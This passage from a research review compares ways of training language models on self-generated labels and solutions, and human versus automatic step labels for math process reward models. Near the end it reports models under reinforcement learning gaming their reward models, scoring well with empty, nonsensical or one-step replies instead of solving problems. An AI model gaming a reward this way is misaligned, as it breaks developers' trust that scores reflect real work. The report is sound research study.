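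Experiments also support this. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits of information, in many cases from a single example, can bring out much of the model's maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

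Shrivastava and colleagues inferred their explanation from accuracy and did not measure EDL. The gold labels may also have taught something less valuable than a better grasp of mathematics or helpfulness. On Alpaca, 30,000 human preferences could teach a model that annotators like longer answers, which would raise its test score without making it a better judge.

### Flaws in the original measurements

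Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in ICM's code ended with a space. Llama usually treats a word and the space before it as a single unit, so a separate space in its training text more often comes before a number. Llama continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt ended with a space, it gave a distance from Spain. Removing the space slightly improved accuracy on prompts without examples and improved it more on prompts with random labels.

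This makes it hard to rank ICM against the simpler methods. The ICM scores in the comparison come from the original paper and may be lower because of the space in the prompt, while the simpler methods used the corrected prompt. On the blog task, Llama's accuracy without examples was about 75% in the new experiments, against 65% in the original, and gold labels raised it to only 78%. If the new baseline is right, ICM had about 3 points to gain rather than 15. The researchers suspect that the prompt format explains the difference between the baselines, but they aren't sure.

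The leak in TruthfulQA's consistency rule is more serious. For the question of which is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same gold label, so the rule requires the model to mark them all True or all False. Four cities can't all be the biggest, so a model could choose False without any information about their populations. The simpler methods that enforce consistency used the same rule, so they have the same problem. However, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA when Wen and colleagues removed the rule, so the leak can't account for most of its improvement there.

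Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM's labels. With the official code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65% and then gradually fell to 60%. A developer without gold labels would not know when to stop, so the peak is of little use. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues that they had similar trouble.

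However, the original team's replication with separate code makes a simple bug less likely. Alizadeh and colleagues, who weren't involved in the original work, also got ICM to label moral judgments well with models from three families. These results suggest that ICM can work but is fragile. They don't resolve the doubts about its lead over human labels on Alpaca.

The moral judgments may also have suited the method unusually well. The ETHICS benchmark excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which annotators largely agreed, for example four out of five. Answers that nearly everyone shares should be easier for a model to recover. Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent tests. Since Alizadeh and colleagues did not try random labels or bootstrapping, a much simpler method might have done as well.

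### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The best evidence that coherence itself matters comes from comparing ICM's labels with other labels of the same accuracy. ICM's labels contain errors, yet they work about as well as gold labels. To check whether this was just because Llama tolerates errors, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had their errors in random places. When they put each set in Llama's prompt, ICM's labels did substantially better on every benchmark they tried. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

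Mahbub and colleagues repeated this test with their survey questions. They altered ICM's labels at random, keeping the accuracy within half a point of the original, and averaged the results over five altered sets. ICM's labels beat the altered ones by about 8 points on both the country questions and the American political questions, and by less on the other two datasets. On the country questions, the altered labels were no more useful than a prompt without examples.

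Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than accuracy, but the test doesn't quite show this, because the two sets of labels also differ in which examples they get wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are easy to judge and 20 are hard, and each set of labels has ten errors. ICM's errors might all be on hard solutions. About eight of the random errors would fall on easy ones, so some plainly correct solutions would be labeled False in the prompt. This could reasonably lead a model to treat the labels as unrelated to correctness. Careful people also make most of their mistakes on hard cases, so their labels might work just as well as ICM's. A better control would confine the random errors to examples on which the model is unsure.

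Both teams also tested only prompting, not fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the model sees thousands of examples, so random errors may largely cancel out, but the model can learn a consistent mistake. ICM's advantage over equally accurate labels could therefore shrink or even reverse.

Another of Mahbub's experiments shows that greater coherence can go with lower accuracy. For the three countries where ICM did worst, the researchers corrected four labels per country, on the questions where ICM was least certain, and reran the search with those answers fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, even though the labels became less coherent. When they corrected four randomly chosen questions instead, accuracy was only 42%. These runs all used a single random seed, so the exact figures may not hold up, but ICM's most coherent labelling for Nigeria was clearly not the most accurate.

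## Training on solutions the model wrote itself

A model has more room to improve on human gold data when writing worked solutions than when assigning True or False labels. In several experiments, models learned more from correct solutions they wrote themselves than from correct solutions written by people.

### Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from a dataset called MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from another called APPS. Their method, ReST-EM, repeats a simple loop:

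1. The model writes 32 solutions to each MATH problem, or 64 programs for each APPS problem.
2. The developer discards every solution whose final answer differs from the gold answer and every program that fails the dataset's tests.
3. The developer keeps at most ten of the remaining solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on these solutions, and the resulting model writes the next batch.

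Step 4 starts from the original model each time because training the latest version further gave similar results on APPS but worse results on a different programming benchmark.

PaLM 2-L, the largest model, reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, so more rounds help a little. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score, probably because the model had begun to overfit the small set of problems.

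Models trained this way did substantially better than models trained on the datasets' human solutions. But they also had more solutions to learn from, up to ten per problem, while the human data usually had one. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and compared training on one human solution per problem with training on one written by the model. Training on the model's solutions still worked better.

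This test keeps the problems, the number of solutions and the starting model the same. But it leaves out the problems the model never solved, and the model may learn the most from human solutions to those.

ReST-EM also depends heavily on gold answers. The model supplies the method and wording of each solution, but the developer uses a human answer key to check whether it is right. PaLM 2-L solved fewer than half of the MATH problems, so without the key the developer could not tell which solutions to keep. Some later methods replace the key with the model's most common answer.

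Checking answers against the key doesn't catch bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which has led other researchers to label individual steps. An earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner or STaR (2022), was especially prone to this error. It kept one solution per problem, and when the model failed, it showed the model the correct answer and asked for a solution that led there. When Singh and colleagues tried showing the model the answer, they got many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning.

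### Why familiar wording helps

Singh and colleagues suspected that the model's solutions worked better because they resembled text it would normally write. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested this idea using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(token t | question and earlier tokens))

A token is a word or part of one, and N is the number of tokens in the solution. If the model assigns every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and if it assigns 20%, the perplexity is 5. Both models that Ren and colleagues studied had much lower perplexity on solutions written by language models than on those written by humans.

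They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. ECQA contains multiple-choice commonsense questions with human-written explanations of the answers. The table gives the percentage of each dataset's own test questions answered correctly.

| Training solutions | MATH algebra | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Human | 20.6 | 43.4 | 68.0 |
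| GPT-4's | 30.2 | 59.7 | 72.2 |
| Mistral's own, if correct | 25.7 | 44.9 | 58.6 |
| Human, reworded by Mistral | 19.6 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| Mistral's own, corrected by GPT-4 | 31.4 | 56.2 | 69.9 |

Training on GPT-4's solutions beat training on human ones by almost 10 points on algebra. But GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Mistral, and its algebra solutions were twice as long as the human ones, so this result alone is weak evidence that familiarity matters.

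Length does not seem to explain it. Mistral scored only 23.9% after training on even longer, step-by-step solutions from GPT-4. In another test, GPT-4 paraphrased its own solutions, and Ren and colleagues sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral scored 30.3% after training on the more familiar versions (average perplexity 2.10) and 23.1% after training on the less familiar ones (4.66). GPT-4 wrote both sets, so its greater ability can't account for the difference, but unusual wording may also have made some solutions less clear.

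Having the student model write its own training solutions is the best way to rule out a stronger author as the cause of the gains. Ren and colleagues showed Mistral two of its own correct solutions as examples of its style, asked it to reword the human solutions, and kept the results that still had the right answer. Training on the reworded solutions raised GSM8K accuracy by 7.6 points over training on the originals, or about 100 of the 1,314 test problems, even though only 74% of the rewordings passed the check. Training on GPT-4's solutions raised it by 16.3 points, so Mistral got nearly half of that gain without help from a better model.

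Rewording was less successful on algebra, where only 24% of the new solutions had the right answer. Training on the reworded solutions gave a score of 19.6%, against 17.4% for training on the human originals for the same 240 problems. The difference is about 17 test problems and could easily be chance. Mistral's own correct solutions are better evidence, since they covered only the problems it could solve in five attempts, yet training on them still gave a higher score than training on human solutions to all 1,000.

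In the last row of the table, Mistral wrote the solutions and GPT-4 changed as little as possible to correct them. Training on these corrected solutions worked about as well as training on GPT-4's own solutions on algebra, and somewhat less well on the other two datasets. A stronger model therefore seems to help mainly by making the solutions correct, and much of the remaining benefit comes from wording close to what the student would write itself.

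On ECQA, Mistral scored 9.4 points lower when trained on its own explanations than when trained on human ones. Ren and colleagues found that many of Mistral's explanations reached the right option through poor reasoning. Each question has five options and Mistral had five attempts, so random guessing would produce at least one correct answer for 67% of the questions. Checking only the final answer is therefore a weak filter, and the familiar wording of the explanations can't make up for the poor reasoning it lets through.

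Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that repetitive or step-by-step answers can have low perplexity even when the model would rarely write that way. They proposed measuring perplexity after showing the model one of its own answers to another question. Choosing training data by this measure gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, 0.7 points better than always using the best single source. Familiarity is thus a useful explanation, but so far it has helped only modestly in choosing data.

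### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

ReST-EM can't learn from a problem that the model never solves, because the filter leaves nothing to train on. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this limit with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses two copies of the same model. The "student" sees only the question. The "teacher" also sees a demonstration, which is a gold solution, and an instruction to respond in its own way. Training then proceeds as follows:

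1. The student writes an answer.
2. At each position in that answer, the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token.
3. The training algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, by between 1% and 5% of the gap.

Take Arnel's pencils again, with invented probabilities. The student has written "The friends get 40 pencils, so Arnel started with" and gives "40" a 60% chance and "50" a 20% chance. The teacher has seen the solution and gives them 5% and 90%. Shenfeld and colleagues show that SDFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token earns the reward

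log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

The reward is −2.48 for "40" and +1.50 for "50". The reward is zero where the two copies agree, so the student can keep its own wording while learning to correct the sum.

This only works if the demonstration makes the teacher better without making it write very differently. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the training examples alone and 100% with a demonstration. The researchers read 50 of its answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

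SDFT needs more gold data than ReST-EM, which can work with final answers alone. The demonstration supplies the new information, and the model turns it into a training signal that fits its own writing style.

### Compounding errors and on-policy data

Shenfeld and colleagues tried having the teacher write all the answers in advance and training the student on those. This beat ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than SDFT, probably because the student also needs practice continuing from its own mistakes.

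In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the next word of a correct solution, given the correct words before it. After training, the model has to continue text it wrote itself. One mistake can put it in a situation that never came up in training, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call these compounding errors.

Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each. It will finish without a mistake 61% of the time. If it can't recover from mistakes, it will fail the other 39% of the time. If it learns to correct half of them, its success rate rises to 78%.

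On-policy data is text that the current model generated, so it includes the model's own mistakes. In SDFT, the teacher's probabilities show what to write after a mistake. ReST-EM's solutions are nearly on-policy because a recent version of the model wrote them, but its filter discards failed attempts, which contain most of the mistakes.

### New skills, new facts and forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on three tasks and measured its average percentage score on six unrelated benchmarks after each training run.

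| Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Six other benchmarks | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 |
| Six other benchmarks | 65.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Six other benchmarks | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT did better on every new task than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and they forgot very little. The largest difference was in following instructions, where the score fell from 74.3% to 35.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry but only to 66.8% after SDFT. When the researchers trained one model on all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost much of each skill once training on the next task began.

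Familiar wording may reduce forgetting because it requires smaller changes to the model. To reproduce a solution in someone else's style, a model has to change many probabilities unrelated to whether the solution is right. Ren and colleagues saw a similar effect in Mistral. Training on human algebra solutions lowered its GSM8K score from 41.3% to 26.4%, whereas training on GPT-4's algebra solutions raised it to 55.3%.

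However, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations, so that result compares Qwen's wording with another model's rather than with a person's. SDFT also used 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse on chemistry than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because small models make poor use of the demonstration. It was 4 points ahead with 7 billion parameters and 7 points ahead with 14 billion.

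The researchers also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. The model answered 89% of the test questions fully correctly after SDFT, against 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

These scores overstate SDFT's benefit because its teacher had both the article and the answer, while ordinary fine-tuning used only questions and answers. The strict score fell to 75% when the teacher had only the article, and lower still when it had only the answer. SDFT learned fewer new facts when it used the same information as ordinary fine-tuning.

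A later experiment points the same way. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) taught three models about recent news and showed the teacher only the gold answer. SDFT scored under 11% with all three, while ordinary fine-tuning scored between 35% and 48%. Zhu and colleagues argue that a student that knows nothing about an event writes a wrong answer, which the teacher can't usefully guide it to continue. If the student has already placed an earthquake in the wrong country, for example, even a well-informed teacher may rate a city there as a likely continuation.

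Zhu and colleagues also found that SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on average across four skills, including tool use and chemistry. They used the same training settings for both methods, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned the settings for each method separately. Some of the shared settings may have been wrong for SDFT, since it left one Llama model less accurate than before training. Still, SDFT's advantage on new skills is evidently less dependable than it first appeared.

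Zhu's alternative still trains on the text of the gold answer, but with softer targets. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give each gold token a probability of 100%. In Zhu's method, a teacher that has seen the gold answer might give most of the probability to "weight" and some to "mass", and the student learns to match those probabilities. This improved average accuracy on new skills by 0.6 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, with slightly less forgetting in most cases. So part of the benefit of self-distillation may come from softer targets, even without on-policy data.

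### Forgetting over a longer sequence

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) is similar to SDFT but is designed for tasks with automatic checks. The teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message, or one of the student's successful attempts at the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) compared SDPO with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that favours rollouts with above-average scores for the same problem. SDPO reached 48.8% on a programming benchmark, against 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts.

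*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that this faster learning can be followed by large losses in accuracy. The researchers trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. After the first stage, SDPO had raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 33% to 56%, while GRPO had raised it to 45%. By the end, SDPO had fallen back to 34% on mathematics and was at 10% on tool use, far below the original model's 49%. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

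When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third task and scored close to zero. The teacher can pick up the student's errors and quirks and then pass them back. In tests on mathematics alone, updating the teacher once every ten steps by an equivalent amount raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting. Reinforcement learning tends to raise the success rate while changing the model as little as possible. A self-distillation teacher may also favour a particular format or line of reasoning when others would work equally well, and each preference moves the student further from the original model.

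These results don't contradict the earlier finding that SDFT causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO and tested neither SDFT nor ordinary fine-tuning. The results do show that a model trained by self-distillation can forget badly over several tasks, whereas Shenfeld's sequence had only three tasks.

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of when self-distillation should preserve old skills. It represents reasoning as a path through a network, with many easy steps and a few hard ones. The teacher receives hints about only the hard steps, so training changes only those. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every step along the gold path, including easy steps that earlier tasks used differently. Under the paper's assumptions, self-distillation never makes a correct hard step from an earlier task less likely,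 while ordinary fine-tuning eventually eliminates old paths that conflict with the new task.

But the theory assumes that related tasks never need different hard steps from the same point, which rules out conflicts at the steps self-distillation changes. It also assumes that the original model handles the easy steps well, because self-distillation would leave most errors there uncorrected. In a small experiment, Qwen3-1.7B kept its algebra skills when it learned probability through self-distillation, but lost some of them when it learned through ordinary fine-tuning. Each hint in that experiment addressed a single mistaken step, whereas SDFT's teacher sees a whole solution and can change the student's answer anywhere.

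### Rewording expert solutions before training

Another approach is to make expert solutions more familiar before training and then use ordinary fine-tuning. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, have the model write its own version with the expert solution in view. The algorithm then repeatedly cuts this version at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts the new version with probability

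min(1, [p(new) / p(old)] × [q(old) / q(new)])

Here p is the probability that the model writes a version when it sees only the question, and q is the probability that it proposes that version when it also sees the expert solution. If two versions are equally easy to propose, the algorithm always accepts the more natural one (the one with higher p) and sometimes accepts the less natural one. The second ratio keeps the algorithm from favoring a version just because the rewriting prompt produces it often. The algorithm builds each solution in blocks of 32 tokens and tries ten rewrites per block.

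On the harder MATH problems, the base model Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.5%. Fine-tuning on the expert human solutions lowered this to 24.3%, while fine-tuning on reworded versions of the same solutions raised it to 49.5%. GRPO reached 45.7% and self-distillation only 26.7%. Some of the gain from rewording may come from fuller explanations, because the prompt asked the model to include its thinking.

Tests on chemistry help separate these explanations. Training on solutions rewritten once in the model's own words gave 61.3% accuracy, about the same as training on the original GPT-5 solutions (61.8%), while repeated rewriting raised accuracy to 66.0%. Accuracy tended to rise as further rewriting brought the text closer to what the model would naturally write.

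The improvement also depended on which model rewrote the solutions. Qwen did worse when it trained on solutions that the algorithm had adapted for Olmo, another open model, than with any other method. This counts against the view of Ren and colleagues that one language model's writing is generally familiar enough for another to learn from, and it gives developers a reason to have the student model do the rewriting.

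Repeated rewriting also reduced forgetting, though not always by enough for a developer who needs the model's earlier skills. After training on chemistry, the average score on other benchmarks fell from 59.7% to 58.6%, compared with 52.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on medicine, it fell to 51.6%, compared with 35.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With repeated rewriting, the model therefore gained 10 points in medicine but lost 8 on the other benchmarks.

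## Automatic and human labels for steps of reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer lets bad reasoning through, as happened with many of Mistral's commonsense explanations. A process reward model can catch such cases because it scores each step of a solution separately. Training one requires a label for every step, and since 2023 researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether people or models supply better labels.

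### Human labels for 800,000 steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of solutions to MATH problems as positive (correct and reasonable), negative or neutral (ambiguous). The resulting OpenAI dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. When choosing which to have labelled, the researchers favoured wrong solutions that their latest reward model had rated highly, since each of these exposed an error in the reward model.

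"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its finished reward model by best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the problem counts as solved if the final answer is right. A solution's score was the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct, so three steps at 0.9 give 0.73, while two at 0.9 and one at 0.3 give 0.24. Selecting with this reward model solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of selecting with one trained only on whether final answers were right.

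### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a calculation. A model called the completer continues the solution several times from the step in question, and a program compares each final answer with the gold answer. The "soft" label is the share of successes:

label = continuations that reach the gold answer / all continuations

Suppose a solution to Arnel's pencil problem begins "The friends get 5 × 8 = 40 pencils." If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, 5 pencils per box, the step scores 6/8, or 0.75. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, so here it is 1. Nobody has to read the steps, but the method needs a gold answer to every problem.

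The score measures the chance of reaching the correct answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting errors. If a solution begins with "5 × 8 = 45" and the completer later corrects the product to 40 and reaches the right answer, the wrong step gets credit. If the first step is correct but all eight continuations leave out the ten pencils Arnel kept, dividing 40 by ten boxes to get the wrong answer of 4, that step gets a 0.

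With hard labels, extra continuations help identify correct steps when the rest of the problem is hard, but they also cause more wrong steps to be labeled correct. If the completer has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from some step, at least one of four continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues found that hard labels were most accurate with four continuations, and suspected that accuracy then declined because the completer repaired earlier mistakes.

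According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), early steps are a particular problem because the outcome is still uncertain. If the completer makes a fatal mistake in 5% of its steps, a correct step scores about 0.90 with two steps to go but only about 0.60 with ten.

### The first claim

Wang, Li and colleagues had models write about 270,000 solutions to MATH problems and trained a reward model on hard labels for their steps. The reward model then chose among 256 solutions that a fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B wrote for each of 500 test problems. Its choices were right on 44.5% of the problems, compared with 39.4% for the most common answer and 40.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. It also beat a reward model trained on PRM800K, but the paper plots that comparison as a curve without giving the other model's score.

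Wang, Li and colleagues offered two explanations. The human labels were for GPT-4's solutions, while the reward model had to judge LLaMA's, and their own dataset was four times as large as the human-labeled one. Either difference could explain the result even if the continuation labels were no better than human ones.

The labels were probably less accurate than they first seemed. Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found 86% of the hard labels correct, but those steps came from GSM8K, which is much easier than MATH, and the completer was larger than the one they used to build the dataset. When Xie and colleagues applied the method to solutions from PRM800K's test set, the hard labels matched the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time. Using a stronger completer didn't reliably help, as one with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 1.5 billion that specialized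 in mathematics.

Other researchers also had trouble with PRM800K. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that the dataset was "largely ineffective" for judging solutions from Google's PaLM 2, because even best-of-N selection easily exploited the errors of a reward model trained on it. The researchers hypothesized that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset, and they switched to continuation labels.

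A more direct test gave little support to the idea that PRM800K's main handicap was its mismatch with the model under test. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Gemini Pro to produce a dataset in the style of Math-Shepherd, so that the labels matched the model they were testing. They then used several reward models to weight a vote among 64 Gemini solutions to each problem. The vote was right on 67.2% of problems with the matched labels, 67.6% with PRM800K and 67.2% with no reward model. The matched labels therefore gave no advantage, but there may have been far fewer of them than in PRM800K, because this way of labelling yielded only 200,000 labels on a budget that gave the team's own method 15 million.

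That method, OmegaPRM, did reach 69.4%. It looks for the first mistake by having the completer continue from the middle of a solution. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the mistake must be in the second half; otherwise it is probably in the first. The search then repeats within that half. The researchers also dropped problems that were too easy or too hard for the completer. OmegaPRM's lead over PRM800K is 9 problems out of 500, and the researchers trained on nearly twice as many labels.

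### The Qwen team's revision

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of labels by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on each. The team produced its own continuation labels for 860,000 solutions by Qwen models. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each step in the same solutions was correct. The human labels came from PRM800K.

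They tested the reward models on finding mistakes as well as on best-of-8 selection. For this they used *ProcessBench*, for which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics locate the first mistake, if any, in 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a reward model that approves everything gets 0.

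| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Qwen's continuation labels scored highest on best-of-8, but the scores spanned only 1.6 points, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%. Human labels beat Qwen's continuation labels by 16 points at finding mistakes, with less than a third as many examples.

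The two tests give different results because best-of-8 gives credit for a right answer however the model reached it. Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in the reasoning of 3.5% of solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. A reward model that correctly marks down such solutions may lose points on best-of-8. When Zhang and colleagues tested only solutions of this kind, the model trained on human labels found the mistake in 38.2% of cases and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data in 3.8%. Math-Shepherd first beat PRM800K on best-of-N, so that result was never good evidence that continuations identify wrong steps better than people do.

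The continuation labels also failed on hard problems, as one would expect. They beat human labels on GSM8K by 74.0 to 68.2, but on another set of olympiad problems, the model trained on them accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, against 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. The completer presumably made mistakes so often on hard problems that many correct steps in the training data had a label of 0.

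ProcessBench may favour human labels somewhat, because the people who made its gold labels were looking for the same thing as PRM800K's annotators. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts, out of at most five, agreed on them. Still, a 16-point gap is large, and the model trained on human labels had to generalise from GPT-4's solutions to those of Qwen and Llama.

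Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods by keeping only solutions for which the judge and the continuations put the first mistake at the same step. This filter removed about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. With 1.5 million filtered examples, F1 rose to 73.5 and best-of-8 accuracy to 67.6%, both above the results for human labels.

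The winning dataset was almost six times as large as the human one and relied on a judge ten times the size of the model being trained, so the result doesn't show that a model's own labels are better than human ones. The judge's strength can't fully explain the result, because the judge scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly. The gold answers used to check the continuations probably supplied information that the judge lacked.

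### Comparisons from 2026

In all these comparisons, the human labels covered different solutions from the automatic ones. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, removed that difference by using PRM800K's solutions for both. They trained two reward models from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one on the human labels and the other on Qwen's own judgments, with no gold answers.

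To obtain those judgments, the method scores each possible position of the first mistake. It marks the steps before that position with a plus and the mistaken step with a minus, then adds up the log probabilities Qwen gives the marks. Suppose Qwen gives a 90% probability to a plus after step 1 and a 70% probability to a minus after step 2. A first mistake at step 2 then scores log 0.9 + log 0.7, or −0.46, while marking both steps correct scores log 0.9 + log 0.3, or −1.31. Like ICM, the method scores solutions together, about 13 at a time, and needs a penalty to stop it from giving them all the same label.

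On best-of-8, the reward model trained on self-labels averaged 60.1% and the one trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. This near-tie means little because eight other reward models in the same test all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. On ProcessBench, the self-labelled model averaged about 48, up from 37 when Qwen scored each solution separately. But Zheng and colleagues had reached 52 with the same Qwen model by asking it to write critiques and taking a majority vote, so the self-labels didn't capture all of its ability.

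Self-labels had a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning. When the human-labelled reward model was used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run collapsed within 50 training steps because the model found ways to score well without solving problems. With the self-labelled reward model, training finished and accuracy on MATH reached 82.9%, against 80.1% when the reward came from checking final answers. Both reward models eventually failed when used to train another model. The human-labelled one led to empty or nonsensical replies after about 30 training steps, and the self-labelled one led to one-step solutions after about 100.

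The difference in results may come from the training method rather than the labels. Gadetsky and colleagues trained the self-labelled reward model with a term that discourages overconfident judgments, but used ordinary fine-tuning for the human-labelled one. Adding a similar term to the human-labelled training would help test this explanation. The researchers haven't fully explained the result.

Continuation labels have also improved. Xie and colleagues used a small judge model to discard any continuation that reached the right answer by correcting the step being labelled. This raised the reward model's F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. F1 rose to 57.4 when the reward model also replaced labels that differed strongly from its own predictions and was then retrained. This is about the same as the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, though the two results come from separate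 experiments.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model as judge to label the steps of a system that answers questions by searching documents. The researchers labelled 50 of the system's attempts and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. A stronger model also checked the judge's labels, and the kappa between the two models was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where it is less clear what counts as a good step.

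### Two kinds of mismatch

A continuation label depends on which model does the continuing. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) divides a reward model's error into two parts:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the chance that the completer reaches the right answer from a given step, and q₂ is the same chance for the model whose solutions the reward model will judge. Suppose the score is 0.70, q₁ is 0.75 and q₂ is 0.30. The score is then 0.40 higher than q₂, which is the sum of −0.05 (the score minus q₁) and 0.45 (q₁ minus q₂). More training data for the reward model can reduce only the first difference.

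Human labels don't have the second part, because 5 × 8 is 40 no matter which model wrote the step. A reward model trained on them can still do badly on a new model's solutions if these contain unfamiliar steps or mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues suspected this mismatch, and it may well have hurt PRM800K's results in their experiment. But in the Qwen comparison, a model trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions was better at finding mistakes by Qwen and Llama than one trained on continuation labels for Qwen's own solutions. For that purpose, the accuracy of the labels evidently mattered more than whose solutions they described. None of these experiments measured the effect of the mismatch by comparing new human labels with continuation labels when both describe the target model's own solutions.

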